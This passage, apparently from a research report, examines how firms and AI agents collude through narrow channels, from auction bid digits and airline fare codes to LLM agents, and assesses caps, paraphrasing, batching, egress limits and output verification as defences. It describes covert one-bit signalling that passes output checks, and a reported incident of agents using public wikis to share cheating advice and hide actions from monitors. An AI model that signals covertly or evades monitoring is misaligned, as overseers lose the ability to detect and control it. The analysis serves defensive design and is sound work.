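The telephone company USWest used the last three digits of its bids to signal to a rival, McLeod, in a contest over Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. Instead of simply raising its bid for Rochester again, USWest bid $313,378 for Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had held the high bid at $287,000. McLeod had to bid $345,000 to get Waterloo back, and could tell from the 378 that USWest was retaliating for its bids on Rochester. When McLeod bid for Rochester once more, USWest bid $62,378 in another of McLeod's markets. McLeod then stopped bidding for Rochester.

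Bidders could also retaliate without a code. NorthCoast and NextWave were trading bids for Canton, Ohio, when NorthCoast suddenly bid for Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, which NextWave had held for about 100 rounds. NorthCoast won Canton. Cramton and Schwartz searched all 23,157 bids for both kinds of retaliation and confirmed 37 bouts:

| Type of retaliation | Bouts | Bouts in which the sender soon won the license it wanted |
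|---|---|---|
| With a market number in the bid | 23 | 12 |
| Without a market number | 14 | 7 |

The success rate was almost the same with and without the code, although 37 bouts are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Cramton and Schwartz left out many uncoded bids that worked at once, because they couldn't distinguish them from coincidence. Uncoded retaliation may therefore have worked more often than the table shows.

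Six bidders started 32 of the 37 bouts. They won 476 licenses, about 40% of the available spectrum, weighted by population. On two of the three blocks of spectrum, they paid $2.52 per person covered, while the other bidders paid $4.34. Part of this gap comes from Sprint, which did not signal and paid unusually high prices. After adjusting for Sprint and differences between markets, Cramton and Schwartz put the figures at $3.06 and $4.41. On the third block, which the FCC had reserved for smaller firms and where competition was stiffer, the unadjusted prices were almost the same.

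How much of the discount came from signalling is unclear. Cramton and Schwartz also estimated the loss on only the licenses that bidders won after retaliating, and got $12 million to $18 million in an auction that raised over $2 billion. They argue that this estimate misses most of the harm, because a threat that works never has to be carried out and can keep prices down everywhere. That would fit the theory of collusion, but the six firms may also have paid less for reasons unrelated to signalling. Cramton and Schwartz describe their evidence as circumstantial.

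### Preset bids and hidden names

The FCC responded by replacing freely chosen bids with a menu of preset amounts, usually nine, so a bid amount could carry at most log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits. Using even those bits was expensive, because the highest amount on the menu was typically 80 to 90% above the standing bid. Honest bidders lost very little, since they had no need to bid $313,378 instead of $313,000.

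The menu didn't restrict which license a bidder could choose to bid on. In an auction of 1,479 licenses, that choice can carry up to 10.5 bits, and the auction can't work without it. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) describes an apparent case of a bidder using this choice to send a message in 2006, when the menu was in force. After Cavalier Wireless outbid T-Mobile in Hawaii, T-Mobile bid on Columbia, Missouri, which Cavalier had held for more than 50 rounds. It was T-Mobile's only bid on Columbia in the auction. Cavalier took Columbia back and never bid on Hawaii again.

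In 2008 the FCC went further and hid the bidders' identities until the auction ended. Bajari and Yeo compared four large auctions under different rules:

| Auction | Amounts a bidder could choose | Bidders' names | Bids above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| C block, 1995–96 | Any above the minimum | Public | 48.7% |
| Auction 35, 2000–01 | 9 | Public | 1.1% |
| AWS-1, 2006 | 9 | Public | 1.5% |
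| 700 MHz, 2008 | 1 for most licenses, 3 for some | Hidden | 0.03% |

Economists watch for bids above the minimum because bidders can use them to intimidate or signal. The drop from 48.7% to about 1% is striking because bidders with a menu of amounts could still have bid high but rarely did. The last figure is weaker evidence because the 2008 rules allowed only one amount for most licenses.

Retaliation is the better test of the effect of hiding bidders' names. By their strictest definition, Bajari and Yeo counted 38 bouts of retaliation in 2006 and 17 in 2008. Bidders placed more than twice as many bids in 2008, so the rate fell from 2.3 bouts per 1,000 bids to 0.5. In 2008, a bidder who lost a license couldn't see who had taken it, so some of the 17 bouts were probably coincidences, and some of the 38 probably were too.

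Hiding bidders' names seems to have done more to prevent retaliation than removing digits from their bids, and it didn't reduce how much or how often anyone could bid. But MetroPCS, a smaller carrier, objected that small firms rely on seeing who else is bidding to reassure their lenders about what a license is worth. Agents in a team might also need to know which teammate sent a report to decide how far to trust it.

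Bajari and Yeo acknowledge that the comparison has serious weaknesses. The licenses, the firms and the minimum opening bids all changed between auctions, and bidders may have found subtler ways to signal. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, cites Gregory Rose, who studied ten years of FCC auctions and concluded that established firms used signalling to hold prices down.

### Fare fields as a negotiating table

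Airlines used a channel that could carry more information. In the late 1980s, nearly every US airline sent its fares to the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which passed them to the other airlines and to travel agents' booking systems. In *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994), the Department of Justice alleged that eight airlines negotiated through the company's database. The airlines settled without admitting this.

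Several fields carried the messages:

- A first ticket date gave the day on which a fare was supposed to go on sale. An airline could propose an increase by filing a higher fare with a date some weeks ahead, and postpone the date until its rivals had filed the same one.
- A last ticket date gave the day on which a fare was supposed to end, so an airline could use it to offer to drop a discount.
- Footnote codes, such as "A" or "32", pointed to these dates. By putting the same code on fares for two routes, an airline could show that it was offering a trade between them.

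In April 1989, American Airlines offered discounts on a few flights a day between Dallas and Chicago, and Delta extended the discount to all its flights on the route. American matched Delta, but set a last ticket date only days away. It also filed the same low fares, with the same footnote code and end date, between Dallas and Atlanta, where Delta preferred high fares. A Delta employee noted the "obvious retaliation". Delta cut its discount back to two flights, American withdrew the Atlanta fares, and some travelers paid up to $138 more for a round trip between Dallas and Chicago.

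The government identified over 50 such agreements. An economist working on the case estimated that one of them cost passengers at least $11 million in 29 of the 400 markets it affected.

An airline could propose an increase and wait for rivals to reply without losing customers, because nobody could yet buy a fare with a future first ticket date. The 1994 settlement was mainly meant to end this. It banned first ticket dates, so any fare an airline published had to be on sale. It allowed last ticket dates only in narrow cases, such as a sale advertised to the public. It also banned empty or duplicate footnotes, codes with no meaning for customers, and fares filed solely to communicate with rivals. An airline that wanted to propose an increase now had to charge it and risk losing passengers.

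### What happened to fares

Miller (2010), in *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, compared parts of the market that the case was more likely to affect with parts it was less likely to affect. Fares fell in response to the investigation but rose again after the settlement, while the number of tickets sold in the affected markets declined. Miller also studied multimarket contact, the number of routes the same airlines share, because airlines that meet on many routes have more places to retaliate. Its influence also weakened and then recovered. Miller concludes that the case had at best a temporary effect on collusion.

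Fares fell while the government was investigating and rose once the restrictions were in place, which fits poorly with the argument that restricting a channel restricts collusion. One explanation is that the investigation deterred the airlines more than losing the fields did. Another is that by 1994 they knew each other's preferences well enough to coordinate through current fares alone, which the settlement had to leave public. Miller's result is compatible with both explanations.

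At least one airline seems to have signaled to rivals through travel dates, which the settlement still allowed because passengers need to know when they can fly on a given fare. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Settles Civil Contempt Claim Against American Airlines Inc* (2004), American published a fare with stricter advance-purchase rules that applied only to travel from some future date. The date meant little to customers, but it let American show rivals the change with little risk of losing passengers. American paid $3 million to settle the claim and agreed not to use travel dates when starting or matching a fare increase.

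The restrictions also removed information that travelers could use. Michael London, who owned shares in one of the airlines, was the only member of the public to comment on the final settlement. He wrote that his travel agent used to look up reduced fares due to go on sale later, so that he could wait and save money. The Department of Justice replied that such fares were too unreliable to plan around, and by its own figures ticket dates were wrong 54% of the time. But they were wrong largely because the airlines kept changing them as they negotiated. The settlement also removed ticket dates that airlines meant to keep, which might have been quite useful to travelers.

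### Talk, text and numbers in the laboratory

Laboratory games can isolate the effect of a channel, which court cases can't. In *Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments* (Bochet, Page and Putterman, 2002), people decided how much to put into a common pot, as language models did in the public goods game described earlier. Some groups could talk, and in some, people could pay to reduce each other's earnings. Talk raised contributions more than punishment did, and only talk left people significantly better off once the cost of punishing was counted.

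The experiment also compared meeting face to face, typing in an anonymous chat room, and exchanging only numbers through a computer. Chat worked almost as well as meeting in person, so faces and voices were not essential. Exchanging only numbers had no net effect on contributions. A few bits are enough to send the exact amount someone intends to give, but people apparently needed words to explain a plan and promise to stick to it.

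*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 effect sizes and found that communication had a large average effect on cooperation (*d* = 1.01, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations). If cooperation follows a bell curve, an average person who can communicate cooperates more than about 84% of those who can't. The effect was stronger face to face (*d* = 1.21) than with written messages (*d* = 0.46), and stronger in larger groups. The gap between speech and writing is much wider than in Bochet and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because their live chat allowed more back-and-forth than the notes used in many older studies. Whether people communicated only before a repeated game or also during it made no significant difference.

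The topic of conversation also affects cooperation. In *How communication increases interpersonal cooperation in mixed-motive situations*, talking about the task increased cooperation by activating norms of fairness and trust, but talking about something else didn't. A word limit would restrict both kinds of talk equally.

Limiting who may talk seems to reduce cooperation less among people than among language models. Kitakaji, Hizen and Ohnuma (2025) let only some members of a group communicate. People who generally care about others' payoffs cooperated more even if they were left out of the conversation, while more self-interested people did so only if they took part. The language models in the ring experiment almost stopped cooperating when they knew they couldn't receive everyone's messages.

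All these groups cooperated for their own benefit, and there were no customers to harm. Joseph Harrington, Roberto Hernan Gonzalez and Praveen Kujal tested cartel-like cooperation in a 2016 experiment. People playing sellers could either make non-binding price announcements or chat freely. Announcements were enough for two identical sellers to coordinate on a high price. When the sellers differed, or there were more than two, announcements did little to help them coordinate, but free chat still helped.

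This is the best evidence from people that restricting communication can limit collusion. It fits the earlier point that sellers who differ have more to negotiate, which is hard to do with prices alone. The airlines managed to negotiate, but they could also use ticket dates and footnotes, and they had weeks to do it.

### One conversation with a language model

In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. In each round, the players earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 37 and the other got 0. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. Each person played seven games, and the model started every game with no memory of previous games.

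| Partner and chat | Rounds in which the person cooperated | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% | 45% |
| AI, one chat before each game | 84% | 81% |
| AI, chat before every round | 85% | 83% |
| Another person, chat before every round | About 77% | 69% |

A single chat produced nearly all of the gain. In an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler with only human players, chatting before every round brought a further gain, although players in that game also sometimes saw each other's moves incorrectly.

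Only the people changed their behavior when chat was allowed. Without chat, GPT-5.2 already cooperated in the first round of 98% to 100% of games, while people did so in only 50% to 65%. People seem to have misjudged a partner that was ready to cooperate. One bit could in principle have corrected this mistake, but the chat lasted up to three minutes and nobody tested a shorter message, so the experiment can't show whether one bit would have convinced people.

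When people could chat only once per game, a fifth of their statements set out an explicit rule for the game, such as how they would respond to a defection, compared with only about 3% when they could chat before every round. People evidently plan ahead when they expect to be unable to talk later, and colluding agents might do the same if a designer limited how often they could write.

Anwar and Georgalos also estimated the strategies people used when they could chat before every round. When playing another person, 40% copied their partner's last move. Almost nobody did this with the model, and 40% cooperated regardless of what it did. These shares are rough because defection was so rare that the two strategies are hard to tell apart. The comparison between partners is also flawed because the experiments took place in different laboratories, and people had 120 seconds per chat with the model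 but 40 with each other.

### Why agents may need less talk than people

People kept almost all their promises to cooperate, but carried out their threats only about half the time when their partner defected. GPT-5.2 punished defection for longer than people did. People in a group have to keep talking partly because they forgive, waver and misread each other. The GPT-5.2 sellers matched each other's price cuts without any messages, which suggests that agents that punish reliably would need fewer messages to hold a cartel together.

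The public goods game gives a more direct comparison. People did not contribute more when they could exchange numbers, but the language models in Madmoun and Lahlou's experiment did when they could send one-word messages. This isn't a clean test, because the type of message and the details of the games differed. Still, if models already share conventions that people have to establish by talking, a limit that stops a human cartel could be too loose to stop agents from colluding.

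Skill at reading signals also matters. The airlines needed special software to spot linked fares among thousands of daily filings, and travel agents couldn't have found the links because their screens didn't show the footnote codes. Language-model agents can search records like these themselves. However, the traders running on Qwen3-8B couldn't work out a cartel even with 30 words per message, far more than the three digits USWest used to enforce one.

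## What can be capped in practice and what it costs

The FCC's preset bid amounts have almost no downside for honest bidders. Limits on AI agents can have larger downsides, such as lost information, extra computing or longer waits. Engineers accept some of these downsides because messages also cost money. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats messages between agents as an intermediate product paid for by the token. It reports that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many companies' models, rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026.

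### Caps on length and rate

Capping the length or number of messages reduces the capacity for hidden communication roughly in proportion to the text removed, though fewer messages also give a monitor less to examine. Useful work can survive a fairly low cap, as it did in the message-budget experiments, as long as the cap removes text the work doesn't need.

*BANDMAS* tries to choose automatically what agents send each other. Agents that have read different documents each write a message with four parts: a claim, the evidence for it, any uncertainty and any request. Software splits the messages into short passages and sends the receiving agent those most likely to help it, up to a cap in bytes.

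The method measures how much each passage helps by rerunning tasks with known answers. Suppose the receiving agent scores 0.2 with no messages and 0.6 with only one passage, a gain of 0.4. With every passage it scores 0.8, and removing that passage leaves the score at 0.8 because another one contains the same fact, so the gain is zero. The method averages the two gains and values the passage at 0.2. For new tasks, it estimates a passage's value from features such as its type, size and sender.

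On three sets of questions, the caps removed between 53.2% and 77.3% of the bytes, and the method scored higher on average than other capped methods. On FanOutQA, one of the three sets, it scored 0.234 out of 1, and the best outside method scored 0.209. That lead of 0.025 is small, since the method's own results varied by about 0.047.

These savings are large for an engineer but small for a designer worried about collusion, because the software doesn't rewrite the passages it keeps. If the original messages could hide 100 bits, the remaining passages can still hide roughly 23 to 47.

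### Forms with a single valid wording

Dividing a message into labelled parts doesn't by itself remove much of the capacity for hidden messages. The four parts in *BANDMAS* have word limits, but agents still choose the words. The strictest forms allow only one valid entry for each situation, and a monitor can check that entry against the facts.

Software can often fill in such a form itself. For example, a testing program can send "212 of 214 tests passed" directly to the next agent, so the agent that wrote the code doesn't choose the wording. Lampson's customer did much the same by working out the bill from published prices.

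Requiring agents to use a form does little harm in a narrow task, as Pandey and colleagues found. Problems arise when agents need to say something the form's designer did not foresee. Suppose 90% of messages fit a form that leaves one bit of choice, and the other 10% need free text that can hide 100 bits. The average falls from 100 bits per message to 10.9, but the free text accounts for 92% of what remains. A designer could save the most expensive checks, such as human review, for the free-text messages.

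### Rewording

Having a model reword everything the agents send can destroy much of a long hidden message, but a one-bit signal can survive. The rewording also takes time and computing power, and it can corrupt facts, as it often did in Dineen and colleagues' experiment.

At least one company already rewords text on a large scale, though for a different purpose. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own report, Anthropic uses a smaller model to shorten and paraphrase some of the text that its model Fable 5 writes between tool calls. The rewording applies to passages of 50 to 500 tokens and is meant to stop competitors from training their own models on the text.

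Paraphrasing for that purpose is easier than paraphrasing messages between teammates. A competitor needs thousands of transcripts, so the defence can work even if some useful text gets through, and Anthropic wants the paraphrase to be less useful to a model that learns from it. Paraphrasing between teammates has to block even a single short signal without making the message less useful.

### Delay and batching

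Agents can also convey information by choosing when to write. An agent that may send one message at any second of an hour can convey up to log₂ 3,600 ≈ 11.8 bits this way. A system can remove some or all of those bits by holding messages and releasing them together at set times:

| Messages released | Most bits in the timing of one message per hour | Time for ten messages that each answer the last |
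|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.8 | As long as the agents take to write |
| Every minute | 5.9 | About 10 minutes |
| Every 10 minutes | 2.6 | About 100 minutes |
| Every hour | 0 | About 10 hours |

The zero in the last row assumes that every agent has to send something each hour, even if only "nothing to report". Otherwise an agent can convey a bit by choosing whether to stay silent. An agent that sends ten messages in the same batch can also convey up to log₂ 10! ≈ 21.8 bits through their order, unless the system sorts them before release.

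Batching suits work that isn't urgent, such as overnight reports, but it would delay an agent debugging a program with a colleague by most of a day. It also doesn't change the text of each message. Delay is more effective when a secret soon loses its value, as a sealed bid does. The FCC's 2008 rule worked partly this way, by hiding bidders' names until the auction was over. The effect is harder to predict for agents that interact repeatedly, because a short delay can harm cooperation more than a long one, as in Nishimoto and colleagues' games.

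### Fewer links

If 16 agents can all write to each other, there are 120 pairs to watch. Making one of them the lead and letting the others write only to it cuts that to 15. Anthropic's research system uses this lead-agent structure.

When subagents can communicate only through a lead agent, a designer can concentrate monitoring on the lead. If the lead summarises what it forwards, some of the wording that could carry a signal is also lost. But a dishonest lead would control everything the others hear. Agents with fewer links also have fewer ways to check a false claim, and knowing about the restriction can make them less likely to cooperate, as El Mir and colleagues found in a Stag Hunt game. Teams can do better with fewer links if someone knows which ones to keep, as Fan and colleagues found when most of the agents were unreliable.

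Agents that already share a plan still share it after links between them are removed. Cuff and colleagues' result about agents with a common source of randomness applies no matter how few links they have.

### Limits on data leaving a data center

Bandwidth limits are much better suited to protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs in order to run it. A large model's weights may take up a terabyte, or eight trillion bits. The time needed to copy them depends on how fast data can leave the computers that hold them:

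| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte | Time to send one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion bits per second | 2.2 hours | A billionth of a second |
| 1 million bits per second | 93 days | A millionth of a second |
| 10,000 bits per second | 25 years | A ten-thousandth of a second |

A limit of one million bits per second still allows a lot of honest work. If a token takes about 32 bits, agents could send around 31,000 tokens per second.

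Rinberg and colleagues explain why slowing the theft of a model's weights is nearly as good as stopping it. If the weights leave within minutes, no one can react in time. If copying them takes days or weeks, security staff can notice and intervene, and if it takes months or years, the stolen model may no longer be worth having.

Stealing a model's weights takes many bits, and most of the harm comes near the end, because a thief with 1% of the weights can't run the model. With a bid signal, the first bit does all the harm. The same is true of the one-bit facts in the strategic confinement argument, so no limit in the table would protect them.

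Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" controls of this kind, called egress bandwidth controls, which restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments that hold the company's model weights. The document gives no rate. Anthropic expected to lower the limits until an attacker who had already compromised much of its systems would still struggle to copy the weights before being detected. To set the limits, staff had to find out how data was leaving, which also helped them detect and respond to unusual traffic.

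Anthropic still listed these limits among ten notable security controls in its February 2026 Risk Report. According to the report, its protections are not meant to handle sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. The limits were on the list again in August, according to ai.rud.is, although the public version withheld caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying them.

The strictest limit is a network with no outside connection. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it doubted such networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its staff down, and it planned to run models in isolated environments soon. The update reporting this gives no figure for lost productivity.

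### Checking outputs against what the model should have written

A company that sells access to a model can't cap outgoing data so tightly, because it has to send replies to its customers. Rinberg and colleagues consider a provider that sends out about a terabyte a day. An attacker who controlled the computers running the model could hide the weights in its replies and copy out a one-terabyte model in about a day.

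Their defence relies on how predictable a model's output is once the seed is known:

1. The provider records every prompt and reply, together with the seed used to choose the tokens.
2. A separate verification server takes a random sample of these records. Using a trusted copy of the model, it works out which token the seed should have produced at each position.
3. It flags tokens that an honest run would have been very unlikely to produce.

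The match is not perfect even when nobody interferes, because computers round long sums slightly differently depending on the order of addition, and this sometimes changes the next token. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens could vary in this way. If each had two acceptable values, a 100-token reply would leave an attacker about two bits of choice, compared with 100 bits for ordinary text with an entropy of one bit per token.

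Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models with 500 prompts and replies of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it cut the information an attacker could send out to less than 0.5%, so the theft that took a day would take more than 200 days. The overhead is modest, since a model can check a finished reply in one pass, which uses the hardware several times more efficiently than writing it token by token, and the provider needs to check only a sample. The false-alarm rate is less clear, because the paper gives it as below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the body. Checking a million items would produce up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and about 100 at the second.

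The guarantee assumes that the verification server and the records are trustworthy, that the attacker can't predict which replies the server will check, and that data can't leave through another channel, such as timing. It limits bulk theft but doesn't rule out collusion, because the remaining 0.5% of a terabyte a day is still 40 billion bits, far more than an agent needs to signal a bid.

More fundamentally, output verification can expose tampering with the software that runs a model, but not collusion by the model itself. The check establishes only that a reply is what the model would have written, and Rinberg and colleagues exclude cases where leaking is the model's own intended behavior. If an agent writes "done" instead of "finished" as a signal to its partner, the trusted copy of the model, given the same prompt and seed, would also write "done", and the reply would pass the check.

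In the October update to its roadmap, Anthropic reports that a prototype of the method runs on production traffic and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. As part of this work, the company began digitally signing all of its internal token traffic, which has so far exposed one rare and harmless fault.

### Agents that exchange internal states

Some engineers are widening the channels that security staff try to narrow. An agent that receives text has to process every token before it can respond, so ten copies of a model reading the same 10,000-token document each do much the same computation. An agent could instead pass on the internal numbers it has already computed. *BANDMAS* cites two systems of this kind, KVCOMM and Q-KVComm, which reduce the internal data that models transfer or the processing they repeat.

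The saving reduces readability. A model may represent each token internally as a list of, for example, 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits per number, one list can carry up to 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times the 16.6 bits of a token from a vocabulary of 100,000. Rounding every number to a single bit would still leave 4,096 bits.

A person can't read these lists, and word filters, fixed forms and rewording don't apply to them. Probes like those in the detection experiments might work, since they already use internal states, but they would need training on this kind of exchange. A designer who wants effective monitoring may therefore have to forbid such exchanges and accept slower or more expensive agents.

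Requiring text does not guarantee that a monitor will learn much from it. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests of its model Astra, the written reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehavior than before.

### Channels that nobody meant to provide

All of these limits apply to channels the designer knows about. In September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published a report on OpenAI agents that had been working on some kind of web research test. According to Willison's summary of the report in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026), the agents spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on websites that anyone can edit. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that their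 environment was meant to let them read the internet but not write to it.

Nolan reports that the agents made more than 15,000 edits to one German programming wiki over about two months. Their messages included advice on cheating in their tests and hiding their actions from human monitors. They continued after moderators began deleting pages. Researchers later said that the agents had reached at least 12 more websites (Nolan, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*).

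OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters reported it. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company described it as misalignment similar to cases it had already disclosed. It said developers had no clear standard for reporting such behavior and that it was working on one. OpenAI did not say in the statement when it had learned of the edits, but unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks.

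A cap on direct messages would have made no difference, because the agents were not sending any. To limit bandwidth, a designer has to count everything that one agent can change and another can observe, including files, databases, calendars and public websites, and then enforce the limit on each. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had also found they could use one of OpenAI's own services as a message board.

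Giving agents an official channel that somebody monitors could reduce their need to find another if they only want to share honest findings. Agents that swap advice on cheating still have a reason to avoid it, however much bandwidth it offers.

### Audit and penalties

A designer can also leave the channel open and make collusion unprofitable, as Garra did with a penalty on overcharges. But someone first has to detect the overcharge or the signal, and limits on messages can make detection harder.

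Suppose a firm gains $4 million when its agents send one hidden signal about a bid. To deter this, the penalty must exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection. In the earlier detection example, a monitor had a 3% chance of catching agents that sent one message and a 37% chance of catching agents that sent 16. The penalty would have to exceed $133 million for one message and about $11 million for 16. Limiting the agents to one message would therefore raise the necessary penalty about twelvefold.

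Larger penalties also cost honest firms more when an alarm is false. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, an honest firm would expect to lose $1.3 million under the larger penalty and about $110,000 under the smaller one. The firm would want an auditor to confirm any alarm before anyone paid, and the auditor would need complete, readable records.

Penalties work best on agents whose interests differ, since each has something of its own to lose. If the agents are copies of one model with a shared goal, it may make no difference to them which copy is penalized. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, counts some unintended coordination as collusion, and penalties can't deter agents from coordination they are unaware of. An audit of outcomes, such as prices or contract awards, can still reveal the harm.

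### Separation of duties

Banks and security teams often divide a sensitive job so that nobody can complete it alone. Anthropic does this for access to its model weights. An employee has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access is temporary.

Among agents, the same principle can deal with the one-bit leaks that bandwidth limits miss. An agent that doesn't know whether its firm will bid can't reveal it, however much information it can hide in its messages. One agent could estimate the cost of a job, and another with no outside contacts could decide whether to bid. The estimate might still give something away, but the agent that made it wouldn't know the decision.

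Dividing up information makes teams less likely to succeed, as TeamGym showed. A designer would therefore want to separate only the few facts that could do serious harm, and would first have to identify them.

Approval by a second agent is a weaker check if that agent tends to go along with the first, as may have happened when Rose and colleagues had pairs of agents review each other's work. Two copies of one model are an especially poor choice because they may make the same mistake or settle on the same plan without exchanging a message. Using a different model can help, as Claude's refusals did in Zeng and Rudzicz's games. But those refusals depended on how the offer was worded, so a person is the safer second approver for the most damaging decisions, though the agents then have to wait.
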